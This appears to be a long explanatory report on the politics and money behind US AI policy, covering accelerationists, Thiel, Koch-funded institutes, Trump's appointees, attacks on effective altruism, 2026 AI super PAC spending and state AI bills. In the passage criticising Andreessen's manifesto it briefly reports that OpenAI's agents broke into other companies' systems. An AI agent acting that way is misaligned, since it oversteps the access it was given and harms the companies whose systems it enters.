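The strength of the argument depends on what China would do, and accelerationists tend to assume the answer. In September 2026 Trump wrote that President Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) points out that Trump did not say where Xi had announced it. Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a race that America must win. David Sacks has defended such sales by arguing that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That might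 be true, but it is a more relaxed view of the race than the speeches suggest.

The manifesto's main weakness is that it relies on the record of past technologies. Most of them did far more good than harm, but nobody would be alive to record one that killed everybody. Markets correct mistakes by trial and error, which works for a bad drug or an unsafe car because enough people survive to fix the problem.

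Accelerationists can fairly reply that someone could say this about any invention, and that a society guarding against every imaginable disaster would build nothing. That is a good reason to demand evidence before restricting AI. But the manifesto doesn't discuss the evidence. It lists "existential risk" among enemy ideas, along with "sustainability" and "tech ethics".

Andreessen argued in his earlier essay that AI can't want to kill anyone because it is mathematics and code and isn't alive. But software can do damage while pursuing a task somebody gave it, whether or not it wants anything. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into other companies' systems.

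### e/acc

The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who had worked on quantum computing at Google, helped start e/acc in 2022 under the pseudonym "Based Beff Jezos". Andreessen later listed the account as one of the "patron saints" of techno-optimism.

Verdon bases his argument on thermodynamics. Some physicists think that matter tends to organise itself in ways that capture useful energy and release it as heat, and that life is one result. Verdon argues that intelligence and markets continue this process. He concludes that civilisation should keep increasing its energy use and intelligence, and that anyone who tries to stop this is working against physics.

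Even if the physics is right, it doesn't follow that people ought to help. A forest fire also turns useful energy into heat very quickly, but that doesn't make it good. According to its founding notes, e/acc has no particular loyalty to biological life, so a future in which machines replaced humans might count as a success. Andreessen's promise that AI will make human lives better is a different and much more attractive claim.

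Unlike AI safety, e/acc needed hardly any grants. It spread through jokes and arguments on X, and its adherents could earn a living by building the technology they praised.

### Thiel and the Antichrist

Peter Thiel objects to slowing technology on religious and political grounds. He gave four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, and recordings reached the press. In the lectures, he described a modern Antichrist as a "luddite who wants to stop all science" and named Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples.

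Thiel thinks that people who are frightened enough of nuclear war, climate change or AI will accept any ruler who promises "peace and safety", a phrase from one of St Paul's letters. He argues that only a world government could stop a dangerous technology everywhere. Such a government would have no rival to restrain it, and its subjects would have nowhere to escape to, so it could become a permanent tyranny, which Thiel considers a worse danger than the technology.

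Thiel has some evidence for the middle step of his argument. Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considered whether civilisation might need worldwide surveillance and much stronger global government if some future invention made mass destruction easy. But most proposals funded by safety donors are far milder, such as safety tests, audits and reporting rules. Governments have also limited nuclear weapons by treaty for decades without merging into one state. And Thiel is an unlikely critic of surveillance, since he co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, police forces and intelligence agencies.

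Thiel once helped fund the work he now condemns. He was an important early donor to Yudkowsky's institute, giving it more than $1 million. In 2014, his fellowship for young people who skip or leave university also gave $100,000 to Vitalik Buterin, who later made the Future of Life Institute's largest gift, in cryptocurrency. Thiel picked Buterin for his talent and had no control over how Buterin used his fortune.

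### Institutes and the Koch network

The free-market think tanks that oppose AI regulation are older than accelerationism. The industrialist Charles Koch has funded the Mercatus Center at George Mason University in Virginia for decades. In 2014, Mercatus published Adam Thierer's book *Permissionless Innovation*, which argued that people should be free to try new technologies unless somebody can show that they would do serious harm. The practical part of Andreessen's manifesto, published nine years later, is similar.

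The Charles Koch Foundation also helped fund the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University. Some of the center's staff left to start the Abundance Institute in 2024, and its head of AI policy, Neil Chilson, had previously worked for the Koch network. Thierer, by then at the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, proposed in 2024 that Congress stop states from regulating AI for several years. Ted Cruz and other Republican leaders took up the idea of overriding state laws. By December 2025, Congress had rejected it twice and the White House was turning to executive action, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

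Koch's money probably had its influence by supporting people who already shared the donor's views, much as Open Philanthropy's did at CSET. Thierer and his colleagues had opposed technology regulation for years before chatbots became a policy issue, and the grants gave them salaries and time to prepare. No comparable estimate exists of how much these donors have spent on AI, because the same institutes also work on issues such as housing and energy.

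Not every institute that promotes progress belongs to this camp. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that advocates faster innovation, took money from Open Philanthropy. Its co-founder Caleb Watney now runs Coefficient Giving's policy work.

### Investors in office

*Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) traces Trump's alliance with the technology industry to a group of venture capitalists who host the podcast *All-In*. One of them, Sacks, held a fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco in June 2024. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump the following month, and Andreessen later said that a meeting with Biden's officials about AI was part of the reason. In December, Trump chose Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

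Other appointments followed. The posts below are those that each person took up in 2025.

| Person | Post | Earlier tie |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency | Venture capitalist; worked with Thiel at PayPal |
| JD Vance | Vice president | Worked for one of Thiel's investment firms; Thiel backed his Senate campaign |
| Michael Kratsios | Director of the White House science office | Thiel's former chief of staff |
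| Sriram Krishnan | White House adviser on AI | Partner at Andreessen Horowitz |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Partner at Andreessen Horowitz |
| Dean Ball | Adviser in the White House science office | Research fellow at Mercatus |

Three days after taking office, Trump signed an order for Sacks, Kratsios and the national security adviser to produce an AI plan. Ball drafted much of it. The administration published the plan in July 2025 and held the launch as a live podcast, with Sacks's co-hosts on stage.

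*Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win* (Goldman, 2025) described ethics and safety as "left behind". That is fair about the overall direction, since Trump's AI plan promised to cut rules and to steer federal money away from states with burdensome ones. But the plan also called for research into controlling AI systems and understanding how they work, and directed the government's testing institute to check the best models for national security risks. Safety donors had been paying for this kind of research.

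### Would Trump have done it anyway?

These people's access needs no detective work, because they held the offices themselves. It is harder to tell what they changed.

The accelerationist donors probably didn't cause the repeal of Biden's executive order on AI. Trump promised to cancel it at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, six months before Sacks's fundraiser, and the Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024. Almost any Republican president would have undone a Democratic order of this kind.

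Their influence on what came next is much more plausible. Trump had said very little about AI during the campaign. Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI* reports that he mused that a deepfake might start a nuclear war, then concluded that since AI was going to happen, America had to lead China. That view could have led to several different policies. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley warn about AI's effects on jobs and children, and Axios counts them as dissenters from what is now the party's position. If Trump had given Sacks's job to an ally of Bannon, the plan of July 2025 would probably have looked quite different.

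However, Trump had his own reasons to favour the industry. The day after his second inauguration, he stood beside Sam Altman to announce a $500 billion investment in data centres. Altman wasn't one of the investors who had campaigned for him. Trump may not have needed much persuading, because he likes large investments and wants to beat China.

Conflicts of interest are a more awkward issue for this group than for the Horizon Institute's donors. Horizon's critics had to explain how a charitable foundation could share an industry's interests, whereas Sacks is a technology investor. In 2025 the White House gave him a waiver to work on AI policy while keeping some AI investments, on the grounds that they were too small to affect his judgement. This doesn't prove that he gave bad advice or advice he didn't believe. He had opposed regulation for years, and he could sincerely hold that view while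 also profiting from it.

One advantage of appointments over fellowships is that the public can see them. Newspapers covered Sacks's appointment the day Trump announced it, while the House doesn't require its offices to report who pays their fellows. Voters can also remove a president. But the Senate never voted on Sacks or Krishnan, and the 2024 campaign was mostly about immigration and prices, so voters had little chance to approve or reject the two men's ideas about AI.

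By 2026, accelerationist philosophy was a poor predictor of what the government did. In June, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, which is hard to reconcile with free markets. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, set off the crackdown, so his call apparently had more influence than the manifesto.

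### How the campaign against effective altruism began

The quarrel with effective altruism was at least ten months old when the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026, although Gyauch-Lewis writes that the post came "seemingly unprompted". Sacks was already using the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" in November 2025, when, in Fortune's paraphrase, he described public distrust of AI as the product of a $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires. The $1 billion figure was about right, but most of the money had paid for research and training, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whom Fortune lists among the backers, had been bankrupt for three years.

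The Pentagon joined the campaign after a contract dispute. Anthropic wanted to bar the military from using its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) says that months of talks had failed over these restrictions. The EA Forum page *Department of War* reproduces a post of 27 February 2026 in which Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to "strong-arm" the military. Forlini quotes this remark alongside the September posts, which makes the campaign look more sudden than it was.

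In the same dispute, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's top technology official and a former Uber executive, called Dario Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. Scribner reports that the "Americanism" post came from the X account of Michael's office, and that he then told Fox News the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Part of the September campaign therefore continued the Pentagon's fight with one of its suppliers.

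That month's calls for a slowdown turned it into a wider campaign. Gold (2026) writes in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration casts effective altruists as "the enemy". On 14 September, Trump compared fears that AI would destroy humanity to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

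In 2023, Andreessen compared AI regulation to Prohibition, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because it made them rich. In his view, the heads of the big AI companies are bootleggers who want rules that keep out smaller competitors. Trump thinks the same rules would ruin these companies, which contradicts Andreessen's belief that the rules would protect them.

### Two documents about Amodei

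In the week of 21 September, a memo about effective altruism began circulating in the White House. The AFP report carried by eNCA calls it "a White House memo". Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that the writer was a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House. Their account is more specific and draws on the memo itself, so "a memo for the White House" is a better description.

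The memo claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts foreigners before citizens, shrimp before families and "possible machine minds" before Americans. Some of this exaggerates real positions. Effective altruists do send much of their money abroad, because it saves more lives there, and some do worry about shrimp. The charge about machine minds would apply at least as well to e/acc, which is indifferent to whether the intelligent beings of the future are human.

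The memo also lists Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, and describes his family connections as "the Anthropic knot". The connections are real. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with its director, Holden Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. But the memo also mentions abortion, veganism and Bankman-Fried without directly tying any of them to Amodei.

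A second document appeared just before Trump and Amodei had dinner on 27 September. *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* (Curi, 2026) describes a brief, written in the style of Trump's posts, which said that Amodei had "a long record of attacking Trump". It was not an internal White House document either, and its origin is unclear. Rivals, investors and political operatives all had reasons to write it. Nobody has shown that an accelerationist donor paid for either document, and guessing that one did would repeat the mistake of those who assumed safety donors were behind Jacob Coxon's resignation.

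The documents did not stop the dinner, which CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) confirms. Trump may not have needed them to make up his mind. Hours before the dinner, he said of AI, "I'm for, 'Let's go and let's win'", according to Constantin's *Let's go and let's win* (2026).

### The replies

Anthropic's leaders have mostly responded by rejecting the label. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and Curi and Caputo note that her brother has also insisted he isn't a member. Their denials may be true of what they call themselves, but they are a slightly evasive answer to a question about their friends, family and early funders.

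A stronger reply is that many people who called for a slowdown are not effective altruists. Altman is one example, and OpenAI directors with ties to the movement voted to fire him in 2023. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made similar calls. Trump would still have to answer them if effective altruism disappeared. Forlini describes the culture-war attacks on effective altruism as a way to discredit the wider anxiety about AI before it turns into legislation. The movement is a convenient target for Trump because most of its members lean left (70%, according to a 2024 survey).

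Singer says the attacks are made in bad faith and compares the lives the movement has saved with the deaths caused by the administration's cuts to foreign aid. The comparison answers the charge that effective altruists don't care about people, but it doesn't show whether they are right about AI. Singer is more persuasive in pointing out that effective altruists warned ten years ago that AI might not do what people wanted, before OpenAI's agents proved it. But Singer also says effective altruists "inspired" company leaders to call for a slower pace, which concedes much of what Sacks alleges about their influence.

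Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) makes a more thoughtful objection to the movement than the memo does. It argues that people rightly love their own children more than strangers, and that effective altruism treats this preference as a defect. The site's founder, Mike Solana, has long worked for Thiel's venture firm, but the argument is old and deserves an answer on its merits. One answer is that a parent can love a daughter best and still give a tenth of their income to strangers, which is all that Giving What We Can asks. This answer works well for malaria nets but less well for the strongest form of longtermism, in which people who don't yet exist can outweigh almost everyone alive.

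The movement's organisers sounded calmer than its critics. Zachary Robinson told AFP that some of its ideas were "just strange enough" that people could honestly misunderstand them, and that the attention was a chance to explain them. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, said the movement was now large enough that "it's actually really influencing the world, and that's getting noticed", eNCA reports.

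## Campaign money and the fight over AI bills

The investors who backed Trump in 2024 could influence policy through one man, but donors who want to pass or block a law have to deal with hundreds of legislators. Both camps have tried to influence who gets elected. Super PACs focused on AI spent between $72 million and $79 million on the 2026 elections for Congress but achieved little. Lobbying has probably achieved more, and it seems to have contributed to the defeat of an ambitious AI bill in California in 2024, though narrower versions have since become law in three states.

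### Bankman-Fried's experiment

Sam Bankman-Fried gave about $40 million to candidates and political groups for the 2022 elections, separately from his charitable grants. Protect Our Future, a super PAC he funded almost alone, spent more than $10 million of this on Carrick Flynn, who sought the Democratic nomination for a new House seat in Oregon. Flynn had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and at CSET, had never held office, and campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics.

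Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won with 37% of the vote, and Flynn came second with 18%. About 13,000 people voted for Flynn, so the super PAC spent roughly $800 per vote. Rival candidates had criticized the cryptocurrency money, which may have put some voters off. But an unknown candidate in a crowded primary would normally get only a few per cent, so the spending may well account for most of Flynn's votes.

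Most of the super PAC's other candidates won their primaries, though many would probably have won anyway. It spent about $1 million on one of the winners, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. In 2026, groups that want stricter AI rules again spent more than $1 million supporting her, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026).

After FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried said he had given about as much to Republicans as to Democrats but had kept the Republican gifts secret. Ryan Salame, another FTX executive, had openly given Republicans about $24 million and later pleaded guilty to making illegal contributions. Donors can also hide political gifts legally.

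### How a non-profit can hide a super PAC's donors

Super PACs must name their donors, but a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit named after a section of the tax code, doesn't have to as long as elections are not most of its work. If someone gives $1 million to such a non-profit and it passes the money to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the non-profit as the donor, and voters never learn who originally gave the money.

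Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, has used this method to support three super PACs: Public First; Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats; and Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that the non-profit had given them at least $5.5 million. Its only publicly known donor was Anthropic, which gave $20 million on condition that none of it influenced federal elections. The $5.5 million must therefore have come from other donors, whom the non-profit would not name. Transformer called this ironic for a group that wants AI companies to be more transparent.

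*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic's gifts later totaled $40 million. The company's condition keeps its money out of campaign advertisements, but the money can still help indirectly by paying for staff and polling that other donors would otherwise have to fund. It also increases the non-election part of the non-profit's budget, so the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections before elections become most of its work.

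Leading the Future, the rival super PAC network, names all its donors, but where their money goes is harder to see. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, alleged in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission that two of the network's super PACs had put over 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum, 2026).

### The two sides in 2026

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million and promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation", Fortune (2025) reported. It wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) cites FEC filings that show $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. The network backs Democrats through Think Big and Republicans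 through American Mission.

Its support for both parties annoyed the White House. In March 2026, a former Trump aide launched Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) that claimed to have $100 million to promote the president's AI agenda. David Sacks endorsed the group, which planned to score members of Congress on their support for that agenda, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Nearly three months later, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record of election spending by the group, and the group's YouTube video had 15 views.

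The named donors to the Public First super PACs are mostly less wealthy. They include Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who gave $500,000, and several Anthropic employees. Dario Amodei gave $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen funded an allied super PAC called You Can Push Back.

After the election, Gage used FEC records up to 6 November to calculate that super PACs had spent $72.3 million. Those on Leading the Future's side spent $27.9 million, and those that want stronger rules spent $44.4 million. The $44.4 million includes spending by groups that draw on teachers' unions and Democratic donors, so it overstates what safety donors spent. Sataua reports a total of $79 million across 68 seats, from Molly White's tracker. The two trackers probably define AI groups differently.

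The better-funded network therefore spent less on candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million left. If it did raise $100 million, it spent about $80 million, at most about a third of it on federal candidates. Some of the rest will have gone to overheads, state elections and its non-profit, Build American AI.

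### The Bores race

Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans. In 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress, and Leading the Future made him its first target. Late that year, Think Big paid $118,350 for its first advertisements against him, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. FEC entries in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* show about $420,000 more in spending between 16 and 27 March 2026.

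Some of the advertising attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, which supplies software for immigration enforcement. Bores left the company over that work, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). One of Leading the Future's donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir. Voters who disliked Bores because of these advertisements were not rejecting AI regulation.

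By the time New Yorkers voted on 23 June, Leading the Future had spent about $8.1 million against Bores. Published figures for spending in support of him vary. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, which leaves about $13 million for Public First, the same figure NOTUS reports in *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. City & State (2026) reports $18 million, and Rogelberg (2026) reports $19 million in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, but these totals also include allied groups such as Larsen's. A government accountability group raised concerns that another pro-Bores super PAC, Dream NYC, was too close to his campaign.

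Micah Lasher won with 39% to Bores's 35%. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and Governor Kathy Hochul supported Lasher, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). Bloomberg and Leading the Future together spent about $18 million, roughly what the safety groups spent on Bores, so the outside money may have largely cancelled out.

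Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash nearly got him elected (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Calvin is on Bores's side of the argument, and little-known candidates often poll badly at first. The $18 million spent promoting Bores could also explain much of the rise.

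Leading the Future didn't gain an ally in Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly a signal to other politicians. A legislator who saw $8 million of attacks on Bores might drop an AI bill even though Lasher supports regulation too. But at least one legislator, Doug Fiefia of Utah, had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, and he won election to the state senate on the same day.

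### The November results

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats on 3 November. The table shows the results for the best-known candidates backed by the two networks, but omits most of the safe seats. Some of these candidates had received the networks' money for their primaries.

| Network | Party | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Democrats | Jared Moskowitz | – |
| Leading the Future | Republicans | – | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint, Laurie Buckhout |
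| Public First | Democrats | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks, Scott Wiener | – |
| Public First | Republicans | Pete Ricketts | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer |

All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Party seems to explain these results much better than AI money does. In Florida, the two networks backed opposing candidates. Public First's Republican arm spent $857,426 on Singer, more than three times what Think Big spent on Moskowitz, and Singer lost.

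Leading the Future's side lost its largest competitive race, for a Senate seat in South Carolina. Sataua and Stan put the spending in support of Graham at $4.8 million, while *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts it at nearly $4.1 million. Annie Andrews, the Democrat, nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, so the industry's help may have hurt Graham.

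Two other groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, opposed candidates they considered too friendly to AI companies. Gage gives their record as 11 for 11, but that counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him. Of the ten candidates who lost, nine were Republicans, in a very bad year for their party. Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the Democratic wave.

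### Why win rates say so little

Leading the Future copied much of its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake said that 86 of the 93 candidates it backed in 2026 had won. By White's count in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Suppose a super PAC backs 80 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and 20 who each have a 50% chance. It should expect about 88 wins even if its money has no effect. If the money raises the chances in the close races to 60%, it should expect about 90. Two extra seats would be a big achievement, but luck alone typically changes the total by two or three, so a 90% win rate doesn't show whether the money helped.

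The same problem applies to losses. Leading the Future could have helped Graham by two percentage points and still lost, since Andrews won by more than four. To measure an effect, researchers would need races that differed only in the money spent. They would have few to compare, because Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

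Donors may also back safe candidates to gain access to them, even though the money can't change who wins. In an experiment published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a campaign group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings with some of its members who had donated to campaigns. The group told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were donors. Members of Congress and their most senior aides attended more than three times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors.

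Money may also have more influence in primaries, where fewer people vote and party labels don't help them choose. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 airing an advertisement for Chris Gober, who won a Republican nomination in Texas. Gober already had powerful connections, having been the chief lawyer for Elon Musk's super PAC.

In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future says it is planning for 2028.

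### Lobbyists gain the upper hand in Congress

Companies also lobby politicians who are already in office. AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future* (2026). That is more than AI super PACs spent on the whole 2026 campaign. The comparison is rough because federal lobbying reports don't show how much a company spent on each issue.

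In 2023, Politico reported on the fellows Open Philanthropy was paying for in Washington. In May 2024, it reported that industry lobbyists had gained the upper hand. IBM and Meta led a loose campaign that also included Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and Charles Koch. They argued that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would help China.

Politico's best evidence was that some legislators had changed their tone. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said in 2023 that AI "freaked" him out. A year later, he said he would need to know what specific threat a law was meant to stop. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the House's AI task force with Lieu, said after months of talks with IBM and its allies that licensing the most advanced AI would be "the wrong path".

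The lobbyists may have persuaded Lieu, but a year without a catastrophe could have had the same effect. Obernolte has a master's degree in AI and probably needed less persuading. The report does show that the safety donors lost the advantage of their early access to Congress once large companies started competing for legislators' attention.

### SB 1047

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, then a state senator for San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill covered AI models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut the model down. The state could have sued a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

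In California, outside groups that propose or promote a bill are called its sponsors. SB 1047 had three, with different donors and interests:

- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the centre behind the 2023 extinction statement. Open Philanthropy and FTX had given the centre millions of dollars, but those grants don't show who paid for the Action Fund's campaign.
- Encode, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports, began as a student campaign against biased algorithms.
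- Economic Security California Action belongs to a network co-founded by Chris Hughes, another of Facebook's founders, and better known for supporting guaranteed incomes.

AI safety donors helped fund at least two of the groups behind the bill, directly or through a sister organisation, so it is plausible that their money affected the bill's contents. But Wiener represented the city where many of the leading AI companies are based, and could have taken up the issue on his own.

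Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democratic members of Congress. They argued that developers could not foresee every use of a model, and that the threat of lawsuits would discourage companies from releasing models for others to modify. This was a serious objection, because a developer can't shut down copies running on other people's computers. Wiener amended the bill so that the shutdown rule covered only copies under the developer's control.

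Anthropic also asked for changes. Wiener dropped a plan for a new regulator and limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. In August, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk, Geoffrey Hinton and the actors' union supported the bill, and the legislature passed it by large majorities.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Rogelberg attributes the veto to worries that the bill was too broad and would stifle innovation. But in his veto letter, Newsom also objected that a law covering only the largest models would miss smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. He wanted rules that depended more on how people used a model.

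Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and friend of Newsom's, to fight the bill. This is good evidence that the firm had access to the governor. Its lobbying may plausibly have caused the veto, but Newsom had his own reasons to avoid upsetting an industry that pays a lot of tax in California. He was also not against all AI regulation, since he had signed narrower AI laws that month, including some on deepfakes.

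### What survived

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener used their recommendations in a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after rejecting the first one. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Encode was again a sponsor. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
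| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Outside audits | Yearly | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum first fine | 10% of the cost of computing used in training | $1 million | $1 million |

SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of up to $100 million for a model that used $1 billion of computing, 100 times the limit in either of the later laws. The main duties in both later laws also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which largely answers the complaint that such rules would crush start-ups.

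The RAISE Act was much stricter when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, with fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Shortly after the first advertisements against Bores appeared, Transformer reported that Hochul was considering a weaker version. But the advertisements did not target Hochul, and companies were lobbying her directly at the time, so the timing is weak evidence that the super PAC changed the law.

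Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. Such audits had been one of the most important requirements of California's SB 1047, which was vetoed less than two years earlier.

### The OpenAI subpoenas

In August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to Nathan Calvin's home. OpenAI demanded Calvin's private messages about the bill, including those with legislators. It sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk. The NBC story by a Tarbell fellow was about these subpoenas.

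OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know who was funding these groups. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company, so it was reasonable to ask whether Musk was paying for its work. Encode said he was not. But OpenAI did not need Calvin's messages to legislators about SB 53 to answer that question, and a small non-profit that has to pay lawyers to respond to such demands has less money for its other work. Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission, said publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great". The bill still became law the following month.

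### Attempts to override the states

A federal law could override all three state laws at once. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. Republican governors, state attorneys general and child-safety campaigners had objected to it, so AI safety donors deserve little of the credit for its removal.

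The Brennan Center (2025) noted that supporters of the ban had already made plans to try again. A second attempt that autumn also failed, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026, Demand Progress, which opposes the ban, said Trump and congressional leaders were pushing for it again. Radio Free republished the statement as *New website tracks AI dark money campaign spending* (2026).

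Leading the Future now needs Congress to act because California, New York and Illinois have passed their own AI laws, and inaction favours its opponents. Rogelberg suggests that a slow-moving Congress favours the network, but that was true when the only rules under discussion were federal. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the members of Congress elected in November take their seats.

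## Donors who also own shares in AI companies

Some people who fund work on AI rules also own shares in the companies those rules would affect. Suppose a donor with $1 billion of shares in an AI company gives $5 million to a think tank that wants developers to need a licence. The donor gains $20 million if a licensing law keeps out competitors and raises the company's value by 2%, but loses $20 million if the cost of complying lowers it by 2%. The donor has a conflict of interest either way, but suspecting them of buying a favourable law makes sense only if the law would help the company.

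### The OpenAI grant and board seat

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Critics mention this grant more often than any other. Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board to oversee safety and governance with one other board member. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) states that the grant was "not an investment" and that the funder held no equity.

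When OpenAI asked about money for safety research, Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership. It expected the relationship to achieve more than the money. It reasoned that if very powerful AI arrived within 20 years, an organisation at the front of the field would have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Regardless of what the grant achieved, this was a good prediction of OpenAI's importance.

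A blogger objected in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that the $30 million meant little to OpenAI, and that the real benefit was approval as a safety project. The post probably underrated the money, which was nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million OpenAI later said it had received in donations. But the point about approval is sound, because a researcher wondering whether it was responsible to work at OpenAI could see that a leading safety funder had joined its board.

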